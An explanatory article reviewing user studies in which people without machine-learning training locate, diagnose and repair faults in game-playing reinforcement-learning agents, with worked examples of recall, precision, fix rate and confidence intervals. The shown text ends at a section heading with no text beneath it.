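# How well non-experts find and fix bugs in learned agents: evidence from user studies

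## What a bug in a learned agent is, and how studies score finding and fixing it

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses actions one after another and learned how to choose them through training, without anyone writing down what it should do in each situation. Agents that play games are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to raise the score. What it learns is generally stored as the weights of a neural network, which are thousands or millions of numbers that individually mean little to a reader. A programmer can look for a mistake in ordinary software by reading the code, but a trained network has no wrong line to find. Anyone looking for a mistake in it has to work from the agent's behaviour and whatever view of its internal calculations the developers have provided.

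That is hard even for specialists, and the people who depend on an agent often aren't specialists. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, imagine a test pilot deciding when to override an automated aircraft, and a remote caregiver deciding when to follow a system's advice about a grandparent. In a small number of user studies, researchers have measured how well people without machine-learning training find and repair the mistakes of learned agents, mostly agents that play video games. The percentages they report depend heavily on what they counted as a mistake, and on what they counted as finding or repairing one.

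### The parts of an agent

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small grid game that is useful for defining terms. Farmers work the soil on a tiled map broken up by trees, rocks and water. Skeletons try to kill everyone. Soldiers protect the farmers and fight the skeletons, and a learned agent controls one of the soldiers.

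The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the soldier, the farmers, the skeletons and the obstacles. An *action* is one of the available moves; the soldier can step north, south, east or west, or attack. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, written π: S → A, where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions.

The *reward function*, R: S × A → ℝ, assigns a number to each action in each state. Suppose the soldier earns 1 point for each skeleton killed and loses 5 for each farmer who dies. Training pushes the policy towards the largest total reward over a whole game, so a well-trained soldier will pass up an easy kill to prevent a farmer's death ten moves later.

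The *transition model* is the agent's prediction of what comes next. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), which presents a repair tool for a bot that plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.*, defines the transition function as T: S × A × S → [0, 1], the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For the soldier, T might give a 90% chance that a skeleton on the far bank will be on the bridge one move from now. An agent that plans ahead uses a learned estimate of the game's true dynamics, and that estimate can be wrong. Many agents have no transition model and choose an action directly from the state.

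### Failures, faults and four separate jobs

A skeleton might cross the bridge and kill a farmer while the soldier chases a different skeleton in the north. The farmer's death is a *failure*, a visible result that nobody wanted. The *fault* is the underlying cause, and several different faults would produce the same failure. The developers may have forgotten the penalty for losing a farmer, so that the reward function rewards only kills and the soldier is doing what it was trained to do. Or the reward function may be fine, but the transition model gives skeletons almost no chance of crossing bridges because few of them did so during training. The right repair depends on the fault. Adding a penalty for dead farmers does not help if the transition model predicts that skeletons will almost never reach the farmer.

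Khanna and colleagues take the terms "failure" and "fault" from software engineering. A failure is a decision, visible to the user, that falls short of that user's own standards. A fault, which they also call a "bug", is erroneous reasoning by the agent, and *localisation* means pointing to the part of an explanation where that reasoning shows. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi use "bug" for things Mario visibly does, such as running into an enemy when there are coins above him, so their bugs are failures in Khanna and colleagues' terms. Participants can find such a bug by glancing at the screen, but to find a fault they have to search a diagram of predicted future states for the prediction that cannot be right.

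A person dealing with a faulty agent in practice has four jobs:

- noticing the failure (the farmer died, and should not have);
- localising its fault (the prediction about the bridge is wrong);
- repairing it, so that the soldier now guards the bridge;
- checking the repair for *regressions*, meaning behaviour that worked before the fix and fails after it.

Skill at one of these does not guarantee skill at the next. Khanna and colleagues point to medicine, where identifying the disease is a necessary step towards a cure but may not be enough. People can also repair a failure without localising its fault. In the Mario tool, a user describes a kind of situation and names a better action and a goal. The system then computes a *policy patch*, a change to the policy that applies in every state matching the description. The user does not need to know whether the reward function or the transition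 model caused the failure.

The fourth job is necessary because such descriptions are easily too broad. The patch "When a skeleton is near the bridge, go to the bridge" saves the farmer in one situation, but when there are two skeletons, it sends the soldier away from a farmer under attack. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with contradictory goals for similar states can create unwanted behaviour.

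Few experiments cover all four jobs. Khanna and colleagues tested a structured review procedure on an agent for a strategy game. They asked people to locate and describe faults but gave them no way to change the agent. Other researchers ask only for a diagnosis, such as naming the goal behind the agent's behaviour. A high score on that task doesn't show whether the same people could have fixed any faults.

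### Who the non-experts are

In this literature, a "non-expert" is a person with little or no training in machine learning. The term leaves open whether that person can tell a good move from a bad one in the task, and whether they have programmed before and so have experience finding bugs.

Khanna and colleagues required their 65 participants, 44 of them students, to have at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and never to have taken a class in artificial intelligence or machine learning. The Mario study described its 13 participants more loosely, as "non-experts in reinforcement learning". Of these, 8 had a background in computer science, 3 in design and 2 in the humanities, and all had played the game. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website where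 members of the public take part in studies for pay. They required English as a first language and a secondary-school qualification, and they asked about prior knowledge of AI but did not screen on it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes its 70 Prolific participants, aged 19 to 73, as non-AI experts.

People with more programming skill tend to do better at ordinary debugging. In *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026), 103 crowd workers took a short Python quiz and then tried to repair a broken Python program. Those who did better on the quiz were more likely to repair the program (a correlation of 0.37). The evidence for learned agents is thinner. Towers and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from age, gender, education and prior knowledge of AI and of the game, and concluded that no characteristic predicted performance, although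 their regression accounted for a modest 22% of the variation between people. Calling participants "non-experts" is not enough reason to apply a success rate from a sample made up mostly of computer scientists to the general public.

### Where the test bugs come from

To mark a participant right or wrong, researchers need a set of correct answers, which real agents do not come with. If a failure is whatever falls short of a particular user's standards, two users can disagree about the same move and both be correct. Researchers have dealt with this problem in several ways, each of which changes how hard the task is and what a score means.

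The most realistic bugs are the ones that training produces by accident. Khanna and colleagues wrote scripts to search their agent's predictions for things that the game's rules forbid, such as a base's health going up, and then checked the results by hand. Nobody can dispute these bugs because the rules define them, but the method leaves out mistakes that break no rule. A participant who points out that the agent is playing a foolish strategy, for example, earns no credit. Since the researchers had told participants "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem", some of what they scored as false alarms may have been fair criticism.

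Natural bugs can also be too subtle to study. Participants in pilot sessions hardly ever found some of them. This risked a *floor effect*, in which everybody fails and the study can't show whether one tool is better than another. Khanna and colleagues therefore exaggerated nine of their ten bugs. In one case, the agent's side had four marine-producing buildings, enough for at most four marines in that part of the map, and the researchers edited the displayed prediction to show 21. Exaggerating a bug doesn't change the answer key, but it makes the task easier, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for the agent's original mistakes.

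Researchers can also insert bugs on purpose, which is routine in ordinary software. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025), which compares students with professional programmers, seeded faults in a Java version of Pac-Man with mutation operators, small mechanical changes to the code, and gave the professionals 45 minutes to fix six of them. In a learned agent, researchers can insert a bug by altering the training. Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward function: a point for each dot eaten, a point for each energy pill or ghost eaten, half a point for each moment survived, and a loss of half a point for each moment survived, which the last agent minimizes by dying quickly. Participants had to pick the agent's goal from the list of four. Only one answer is right, so random guessing scores 25%. Researchers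 can also control the difficulty, because goals that lead to similar play are harder to tell apart.

However, this answer key records what each agent was rewarded for, which is close but not identical to what the agent learned to do. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their agents occasionally make moves that do not serve the goal, so a participant can read the behaviour correctly and still be marked wrong.

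Finally, researchers can leave the agent unchanged and alter its environment. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained their bot on the original first level of the game, then built a new level full of situations it had never met, where it got stuck or died at three points. Such failures are natural in the sense that matters most for deployment, where conditions rarely match those in training. This method provides only a partial answer key. Anyone can see whether Mario gets past an obstacle, but the researchers could only infer the underlying faults afterwards, by retraining the bot with altered rewards and seeing which failures went away.

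### The measures, with numbers

Five measures recur in these studies. To illustrate them, suppose the soldier agent contains 8 known faults and a participant, Ana, spends an afternoon on it. She files 6 reports. Four of them match a real fault, but two of those four describe the same one, so she has found 3 distinct faults. She tries to repair all three. Two repairs work, after 6 and 14 minutes, and she abandons the third after 40 minutes. She says she is 90% sure of each report.

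| Measure | Formula | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | distinct bugs found ÷ bugs present | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% |
| Precision | reports that match a bug ÷ reports filed | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |
| Fix rate | bugs repaired ÷ bugs attempted | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Time to fix | time from starting on a bug to the first working repair | 6 and 14 minutes, mean 10 |
| Calibration gap | average stated confidence − share correct | 90% − 67% = 23 points too confident |

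Recall and precision need to be read together, because either can be high while the other is low. Somebody who flags every square on the screen will have perfect recall but very low precision. Filing a single safe report may give perfect precision but very low recall. Ana's precision looks respectable, but she missed five of the eight faults.

Small changes in the formulas move the numbers a good deal. Khanna and colleagues award up to two points per bug, one for marking the right location and one for describing the problem, with half a point for a partial description. For each bug they keep a participant's best marks across all reports and add them up:

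- recall = total points ÷ (2 × number of bugs)
- precision = total points ÷ (2 × number of reports)

Under this rule, a repeated find adds nothing to the numerator of precision but still counts in the denominator. If Ana got full marks on her three faults, her recall would stay at 6 ÷ 16 = 37.5%, but her precision would drop from 67% to 6 ÷ 12 = 50%. Khanna and colleagues caution that their figures are not directly comparable with those from studies that use the simpler formulas.

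Fix rate can also be calculated with different denominators. Ana repaired two-thirds of the faults she attempted, or a quarter of all the faults in the agent. When every participant gets one bug, fix rate usually means the share of participants who repaired it. Fix rate also depends on who decides that a repair works. Moraru and colleagues accepted a repair only if it removed the error and the program then passed tests that the participant could not see, which is a stricter standard than the participant's own opinion.

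Confidence calibration measures whether people are right as often as they expect to be. It may be the most practical of the five for an overseer, because a person who knows when they are guessing can ask for help. Computing a gap like Ana's requires confidence in percentages, but many researchers collect verbal ratings, which can only show whether accuracy rises with confidence. Towers and colleagues used a five-step scale. Among answers from people who had read a one-line description of the agent's next action, 48 were rated "Very Confident", and 21% of those were correct. That is too few answers to show that these people did worse than guessing, but they certainly did no better. Gyevnar and Towers argue on such grounds that a participant's ratings of an explanation measure opinion and cannot stand in for performance. In the Python experiment, participants likewise rated the rewritten error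 messages as clearer, but the messages did not reliably improve their repairs.

### The trouble with timing only the winners

Time to fix is easy to misread. People who never fix the bug have no fix time, so the average often covers only those who succeeded.

Averaging time to fix over only the people who succeed can make a worse tool look faster. In an invented example, ten people try each of two repair tools, with a limit of 40 minutes. With tool A, all ten succeed, in 20 minutes on average. With tool B, the three most capable people succeed, in 8 minutes on average, and the other seven run out of time. If only the successes are averaged, tool B looks more than twice as fast. If each unsuccessful person is counted as taking the full 40 minutes, tool A's average stays at 20 minutes and tool B's becomes (3 × 8 + 7 × 40) ÷ 10 = 30.4 minutes. Even that is too low for tool B, because those seven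 people would have needed more than 40 minutes, if they had succeeded at all. Moraru and colleagues define time to fix over successful participants only, so their comparison of three message styles among novice programmers rests on 6, 7 and 5 people.

Studies can avoid this problem by reporting the fix rate next to the time, along with how long the unsuccessful participants worked. If more than half of all participants succeed, the median time over all participants is also a safe summary, because it does not depend on how long the slowest would have taken.

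Even with everyone included, time is an imprecise measure. Gyevnar and Towers list it as easy to measure but very noisy. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment, Towers and colleagues found no detectable difference between the time people spent on right and wrong answers for three of the four kinds of explanation.

### What ten participants can establish

Samples in this field are often small, and a high success rate in a small sample is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The exact binomial interval shows how wide. If each person independently has the same probability p of fixing a bug, the probability that exactly k out of n people fix it is

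P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

Suppose 9 out of 10 succeed. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true success rate p at which 9 or more successes have a 2.5% chance: 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.555. The upper end is the rate at which 9 or fewer successes have a 2.5% chance: 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.997. The interval therefore runs from about 55.5% to 99.7%. With 90 successes in 100, it narrows to roughly 82% to 95%.

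So a study with ten participants can show that people of this kind can repair an agent, and that success is probably not rare among them. But it cannot distinguish a tool that works for three users in five from one that works for almost everyone. Rare problems are even harder to rule out. If none of the ten participants breaks anything while repairing the agent, the same calculation allows a true breakage rate as high as 31%.

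The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for recruiting ten people who don't represent the target population. It also assumes that the observations are independent, so ten answers from one participant do not count as ten participants.

### Control groups and regression tests

If nine of ten people repair the soldier with an explanation tool, the tool may have helped, or the bug may have been so easy that just as many would have fixed it by trial and error. Only a *control group* can settle this. Its members come from the same pool and are assigned at random to work on the same bug for the same time without the tool. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's Mario study had no control group, so its results show what people achieved with the tool but not how much the explanations contributed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* did include one. It randomly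 assigned 37 people to see explanations and 33 to do without, and asked both groups for the causes of an agent's failures.

An experiment measures the effect of whatever its control group goes without. Khanna and colleagues gave both of their groups the same explanations and varied only the review procedure, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of the procedure, not the value of the explanations. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a "No Explanation" condition in every study, partly to check whether participants do better than chance. They add that a bare description of the agent's next action can serve as this condition.

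Even with a control group, a small study can show a large gap by chance. For example, 9 of 10 people might succeed with a tool and 6 of 10 without it. If the tool had no effect and the same 15 people would have succeeded either way, random assignment alone would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

A *regression test* guards against a different error, counting a repair as a success when it has done damage elsewhere. It runs the old agent and the patched one through the same situations and compares them case by case. Suppose a patch fixed 7 of the 10 starting positions in which the soldier used to fail to protect the farmers, but broke 4 of the 40 in which it used to succeed. The total would rise from 40 of 50 to 43, but the agent would now fail in a tenth of the situations it used to handle. A participant who watched only the bridge would see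 the fix and miss the new failures.

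## Locating faults in a strategy-game agent, with and without a review procedure

An explanation of an agent's reasoning can fill a screen without giving the viewer any idea where to start looking. Khanna and colleagues tested whether a fixed routine of questions would help. They adapted it from the US Army's after-action review, a debriefing in which soldiers and a facilitator go over a training exercise and work out what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. Medical and emergency teams use versions of it too, and a meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur found practical benefits. After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI, puts similar questions to a person who is assessing a learned agent. It has seven steps:

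1. The facilitator explains the rules of the domain.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen at a particular decision.
4. The assessor describes what happened.
5. The assessor describes why it happened.
6. The assessor writes down what they learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor writes down what they learned overall.

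Steps 3 to 6 repeat for every decision under review.

### The game and the agent's search tree

The agent played Tug-of-War, a custom game built in *StarCraft II*. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each of the two computer players has a base at its own end of each lane. At each of up to 40 decision points, a player spends money on buildings. Each building then produces one marine, baneling or immortal per round, depending on its type. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. The units march and attack without further orders. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases are still standing at the end, the owner of the weakest one loses.

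The agent chooses its purchases by building a *search tree*, a branching diagram of possible futures. Three learned functions do the work:

- *Action ranking* scores each purchase the agent could make. The agent keeps its 20 best options, then ranks the opponent's options in the same way and keeps 10.
- *Transition prediction* takes the current state and a purchase by each side, and outputs the state one round later.
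- *Leaf evaluation* estimates how the game will end from a predicted state. It outputs eight probabilities that add up to 100%: for each of the four bases, the chance that it is destroyed and the chance that it finishes with the lowest health.

The agent repeats the first two steps from each predicted state, with fewer options, so it looks two rounds ahead. It evaluates the states at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that hurts it most. For a single round, the choice is

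a* = arg maxₐ min_b V(T(s, a, b)),

where s is the current state, a is the agent's purchase, b is the opponent's, T is the predicted next state and V is the estimated chance of winning. A wrong T or a wrong V can make a bad purchase look like the best one.

Participants saw part of this tree, laid out in rows of small maps with the predicted chances of winning beside them. The screen showed the best two, the middle one and the worst two of the agent's 20 first moves.

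### Ten bugs at two decision points

All ten bugs were faults in the agent's predictions. Five were in transition prediction and five in leaf evaluation. Each of the two decision points contained five of the bugs.

In one of the transition bugs, the enemy has just built its only immortal-producing building, which can produce one immortal per round, but the predicted next state contains two immortals. To catch this bug, a participant had to count the buildings and the fighters and remember the production rule.

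One of the evaluation bugs involves two almost identical futures. The agent's predicted chance of winning is above 99% if it buys one marine building, but 0.1% if it buys two. One extra building can't turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss. The second prediction doesn't look odd by itself, so participants had to compare it with neighbouring predictions to find the bug.

Neither bug requires any knowledge of neural networks. Both were among the nine that the researchers exaggerated.

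### Who did what

The 65 participants were strategy-game players with no training in AI. Their median age was 24, and about three-quarters were men. The researchers assigned each person by coin flip to use AAR/AI (33 people) or to work without it (32). Participants joined by video call, took a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes and watched a sped-up replay. The researchers told everyone that the agent would lose and asked them to find "problems" in its play.

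The replay stopped at the eighth and fifteenth decision points. People in both groups predicted the agent's next purchase, watched what it did, and then examined the same search tree for 10 to 40 minutes.

The control group described what the agent had just done, then marked and described problems in any order. The AAR/AI group also had to write why they thought the agent had made its decision and what they would change. They answered the same three questions for every problem they reported, and they could label each problem. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

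| Average per person | AAR/AI | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports filed | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten bugs | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision, all ten bugs | 0.179 | 0.116 |
| Recall, transition bugs | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, evaluation bugs | 0.208 | 0.075 |

The gap in recall (the share of the bugs that a person found, with partial credit) is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The evidence for a gap in precision (the share of reports that matched a bug) is much weaker (p = 0.046). When Khanna and colleagues split the bugs by type, the recall gap remained statistically significant for both types, but the precision gap was not significant for either.

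More people in the AAR/AI group than in the control group found each of the ten bugs. Nobody in the control group found bug 6, the only one the researchers left in its natural form rather than exaggerating. Bug 6 appears in three variants of a future in which both players do the same things in the top lane. The lane should look the same in all three, but one is missing a marine. This is only one bug, and the researchers saw no pattern linking how much they exaggerated a bug to whether people found it. Still, bug 6 may be the best guide to how an unaided person would do on real bugs.

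Khanna and colleagues report an odds ratio of 5.9 and describe the AAR/AI group as almost six times as likely as the control group to find any particular bug. This overstates the difference, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the control group found a bug, their odds would be 1 to 9. Odds 5.9 times as high correspond to a success rate of about 40%, which is four times the control group's rate. The AAR/AI group's average recall was about three times the control group's.

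### Most of the bugs went unfound

Even with AAR/AI, the average participant missed about three-quarters of the ten bugs. The search should have been easier than usual, because participants had help that someone overseeing an agent at work would rarely have. They knew that the agent would lose. The researchers had also picked the two decision points because they contained bugs, and had cut the tree down to a portion that included the evidence for all ten.

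Khanna and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to the two-hour sessions, which did not seem long enough for the task. That is plausible, although only six of the labels participants wrote were of the "out of time" kind. The researchers also chose not to define a bug or tell participants whether a suspicion was right, since nobody confirms a programmer's guesses during ordinary debugging. They accept that a definition would probably have changed the success rates.

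The labels suggest how the more successful participants worked. Some labels described the agent's reasoning ("bad prediction"), some described arithmetic ("battlefield counting issues"), and some described the game itself ("unit disappear"). Use of these three kinds of label correlated with higher scores, with coefficients between 0.45 and 0.54. Labels that only numbered the problems or gave their position on the screen had small negative correlations with success. Judging by their clicks, one participant worked methodically through the second level of the tree and followed a branch further whenever something looked wrong.

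Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling may have helped people see several errors as instances of one pattern. The correlations can't establish that, because understanding a bug also makes it easier to give it a meaningful name. The experiment also didn't test labelling on its own, since all of the AAR/AI group and none of the control group had the labelling box.

### Structure, effort or time?

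Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the gain to AAR/AI as a whole. But the tested version combined extra questions, a rule about finishing rows and an optional label, and its users also spent significantly more time at both decision points. Any of these might have produced the improvement.

Part of it came from filing more reports. For one participant, the scoring formulas imply that

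recall = precision × reports ÷ 10,

because there were ten bugs. If the control group had filed 13.2 reports each at their actual precision of 0.116, their recall would have been about 0.15. That closes roughly half of the gap between 0.080 and 0.233. It is a generous estimate, since extra reports often repeat earlier finds, but it suggests that sheer volume accounts for a good deal of the result.

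The interface may have increased the number of reports. The tree had five main rows at each decision point, ten in all, and nobody in the AAR/AI group filed fewer than nine reports. Of the group's roughly 435 reports, about 70 had labels such as "no problem" or "n/a", and over 30 had labels like "bored" or "abc". Some people apparently filled in the form because they had reached the end of a row. Such entries would have lowered the group's precision, so the precision figures may understate how much the procedure improved people's judgement. On the other hand, the additional questions gave the graders more text in which to find a correct description, which could earn up to half of a bug's marks.

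The effect of time is harder to separate out, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap in recall. The published test statistics imply that the groups differed by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in time spent at each decision point and by 1.1 in recall. If recall rises linearly with time, even a perfect correlation between the two would leave part of the recall gap unexplained. This calculation is rough, and it would not hold if participants found far more faults in the last few minutes than in the first few.

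Structure could explain what remains. The row rule made people cover the tree systematically, when they might otherwise have jumped between whatever caught their eye. Being asked "why" may have made them explain the agent's reasoning to themselves, which helps students learn in other settings. Dodge (2022), in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, also cites Keiser and Arthur's argument that a structured review frees people from working out how to conduct one. A third group could test these ideas by working row by row for as long as the AAR/AI group, but without the questions.

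Despite the extra work, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the five scales of a standard workload questionnaire, including time pressure. However, 14 of the 65 people did not complete it, and a sample of 51 could easily miss a moderate difference. Dodge describes earlier AAR/AI sessions in which some participants found the questions repetitive. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), in which participants watched 12 agents play a board game, left out some of the AAR/AI questions to reduce fatigue.

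A review procedure also needs something that people can check. In one of the earlier studies, Dodge compared two versions of the search tree, with all participants using AAR/AI. The shallow version showed only the agent's possible moves and their estimated values, and the deeper version also showed the states that the agent predicted. People with the shallow version made 4 bug reports based on the explanation, all disagreements with strategy, such as asking why the agent had not spent its money. People with the deeper version made 9, and some pointed to a specific prediction that had turned out wrong. But 10 of the 21 people whose screens were recorded only panned and zoomed, so they saw only the part of the tree that the designers had chosen to show first.

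### Writing rules for a computer to check

Participants who searched the tree by eye had to notice each impossible prediction themselves. In *Beyond Value* (2022), Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues automated this search for a very similar Tug-of-War agent. A person writes a rule describing something that should never appear in the agent's reasoning, and a computer finds every place where it does. The rules can cover a single predicted state (no immortals without a building to produce them), a transition (a base's health never goes up) or a symmetry (swapping the two lanes should swap the predictions).

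The agent's developers first tried this on one game it had lost, which contained 103,520 predicted transitions. A rule that flagged any predicted rise of more than five points in the health of the enemy's top base matched 26,540 of them, about a quarter. The same rule applied to the agent's own top base matched 2,403. The agent usually won 80% to 90% of its games against a different type of agent, despite making so many impossible predictions.

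Those counts also suggest a possible reason for the low precision in the AAR/AI experiment. If that agent's predictions were similarly unreliable, some of the reports that earned no credit may have identified real errors outside the chosen ten.

Lam and colleagues then gave the tool to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but did not know the game. This is almost the reverse of the AAR/AI sample. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could. They produced 126, which the researchers sorted by hand:

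- 98 were *sound*, meaning that any violation is definitely an error;
- 12 described things that would usually hold, so a violation deserves a look;
- 16 were wrong, because the student had misunderstood the game.

About two-thirds of the usable rules were original, and the rest came from examples the researchers had supplied. The largest group, with 26 rules, concerned wins and losses that could not follow from the predicted state. One student wrote that if the agent's top base has no health left, its chance of winning in that lane should be zero. The ten bugs in the AAR/AI experiment included a similar contradiction, a predicted win in a state where the agent's base had already been destroyed.

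The students' 87% of usable rules and the gamers' 18% precision measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that expertise made the difference. A rule counts as sound if it follows from the game's logic, even if the agent never breaks it, whereas a gamer's report had to identify a particular error on a crowded screen. The students had no fixed list of bugs to find, so their recall can't be calculated, and there was no control group. The students also worked quite differently from one another. One wrote 41 usable rules, mostly exhaustive checks on the limits of a few quantities, while another wrote 13 that covered 10 of the 15 kinds of violation the researchers identified.

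Many of these rules state things an experienced player would know, such as that bases do not heal and that fighters can only come from a building. Writing them in the tool's database-style query language is a separate skill, and Lam and colleagues did not test the tool with people who lacked a technical background.

### Ranking deliberately damaged agents

A person choosing between agents may not need to locate a fault, as long as they can tell which agent is worse. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) measured how well ten people could do that. They recruited the participants, aged 20 to 68, with flyers around the community. Four had backgrounds in engineering, two in computer science, and the rest in art, English and finance.

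The agents played a version of noughts and crosses on a 9-by-4 board, with four in a row to win. The researchers trained one neural network until it beat a randomly moving player 98% of the time. They then made damaged copies by choosing one layer of the network and adding random noise to its weights:

w′ = w + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

A larger σ generally does more damage. The six agents were the original and five damaged copies. The researchers had every pair play 1,000 games to establish the true order. The best agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games and the worst won 503.

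Each participant had two hours to choose pairings, watch games and rank the six agents. Charts showed how the agent under review had scored each square, and participants answered an adapted set of AAR/AI questions after every game.

Two people got the order exactly right, which has a 1 in 720 chance of happening by random guessing. On average, participants placed 2.9 of the six agents correctly, compared with 1 expected from guessing. Of the 31 wrong placements, 23 were off by a single rank. Seven people identified the best agent and seven the worst, but only three correctly placed either of the two in the middle.

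The third- and fourth-ranked agents were hard to tell apart because they were closely matched. In 1,000 games against each other, the third won 526 and the fourth won 474, so someone watching a few of those games would have had little basis for ranking them. Even the "true" order depended on the opponent, because the fifth-ranked agent did better than the fourth against a player moving at random. Dodge and colleagues propose measuring explanations by their *resolution*, the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people detect.

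People who watched more games tended to do better. Four participants watched many games, at a median of about three minutes each, and ranked 4.25 agents correctly on average. Five others studied fewer games more closely and averaged 2. One of the two participants with perfect scores watched 34 games, saw the weaker agent win nearly a quarter of them, and saw the best agent lose to the worst. One of the five who studied fewer games saw the best agent play only once, in a game it lost, and ranked it third.

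These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so more able people may have preferred to watch more games. Everyone also had the charts, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped beyond the results on the board. The defect was noise spread across a layer of weights, whereas training tends to leave systematic errors. Such noise gives people no particular wrong prediction to identify, so their success shows that they could recognise a worse agent, but not that they could work out what was wrong with it.

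## Working out an agent's goal or hidden trigger from explanations

Participants who used AAR/AI looked for predictions that break the rules of the game, but a faulty agent may not make any. An agent whose developers rewarded the wrong thing will play legally and competently towards an unintended goal, and one whose behaviour changes when some rare event occurs will look normal until then. To diagnose such a fault, a person has to infer a goal or trigger that isn't shown on the screen.

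In their *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment, Towers and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers which of four goals an agent was pursuing: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Each question presented one moment from the game, with an explanation of the agent's behaviour at that moment. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a *training clip*, which is a video of what the agent did from a similar position during its training;
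- a *reward forecast*, a graph and written summary of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps;
- a *next-action description*, a sentence stating the agent's next move;
- a *saliency map*, an image of the screen that highlights the parts with the most influence on the next move.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|
| Training clip | 53.0% | 44 |
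| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next-action description | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |
| *Expected from guessing* | *25%* | *5* |

The last row is calculated from the four options. Someone guessing at random gets at least three of four right with probability 4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.05. People with next-action descriptions or saliency maps did about as well as they would have by guessing. Only the training clips raised accuracy clearly above chance for all four goals.

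Only the clips showed participants the agent playing, while the other formats described a single moment. This advantage may have little to do with explanation. Towers and colleagues did not test ordinary footage of the agent, so the experiment can't show whether finding a similar moment from training helped participants. Towers had also helped to develop three of the four methods, including the two that did best, though marking against a fixed answer key leaves little room for bias.

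### Why some goals were easier to spot

Reward forecasts helped participants identify one goal far more than the others. The agent that had learned to lose a life receives −0.5 for every step it stays alive, so its forecast is negative, while the forecasts for the other three agents contain only positive rewards. Participants could therefore identify this agent from the minus sign alone. They got it right 50.5% of the time and averaged about 30% on the other three.

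Even so, participants did not make full use of the sign. Someone who used only the sign, and guessed among the three remaining goals whenever the forecast was positive, would score (100 + 3 × 33.3) ÷ 4 = 50% overall. The participants scored 34.9%. To tell those three goals apart, they would have had to match the size and frequency of the rewards to a scoring rule. For example, surviving earns half a point at every step, whereas eating dots earns a whole point each time a dot disappears.

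Rewards may be easier to interpret when they are broken down by source. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes bars that show how much each part of the reward contributes to the value of each available action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with these bars earned 60% of the available marks for identifying agents' strategies, against 37% for people with saliency maps in a separate experiment. The tasks were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Developers have to build this kind of explanation into the agent and its reward function from the start.

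Saliency maps have a different problem, which is that they show what influenced a move but not how. A bright patch over a ghost could mean that the agent is chasing it, fleeing from it or trying to get caught. Participants had to supply the reason from their own idea of what matters for each goal, and Towers and colleagues suggest that they went consistently wrong wherever that idea differed from what the network relied on. The most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Participants tended to take the dot-eater for the pill-eater, the agent trying to die for the dot-eater, and the pill-eater and the survivor for each other.

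That account is plausible, but the pattern is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If all participants had guessed at random, there would still be about a one in three chance (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32) that the correct goal was not the most common answer for any of the agents. The only error that stands out is about the agent trying to die, which participants called a dot-eater in 37 of 100 answers, when guessing would produce about 25.

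When shown training clips, people struggled most when two goals led to similar play. They recognised the pill-eater 69.3% of the time but the dot-eater only 40.5%. They mistook the dot-eater for the pill-eater more often (46 answers) than they identified it correctly (41), probably because an agent clearing the maze of dots also eats energy pills on the way. Some of the pill-eater's high score may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "pills" regardless of the clip.

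People showed the same kind of preference with next-action descriptions, choosing "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions although it was right for only 100. Choosing it that often would give 36% accuracy on the survivor even if they ignored the descriptions, so the 46.5% they achieved is less impressive than it looks. Towers and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to believe an agent is trying to die. An overseer who assumed the same would miss the badly specified goals that most need catching.

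### Confidence and time as warning signs

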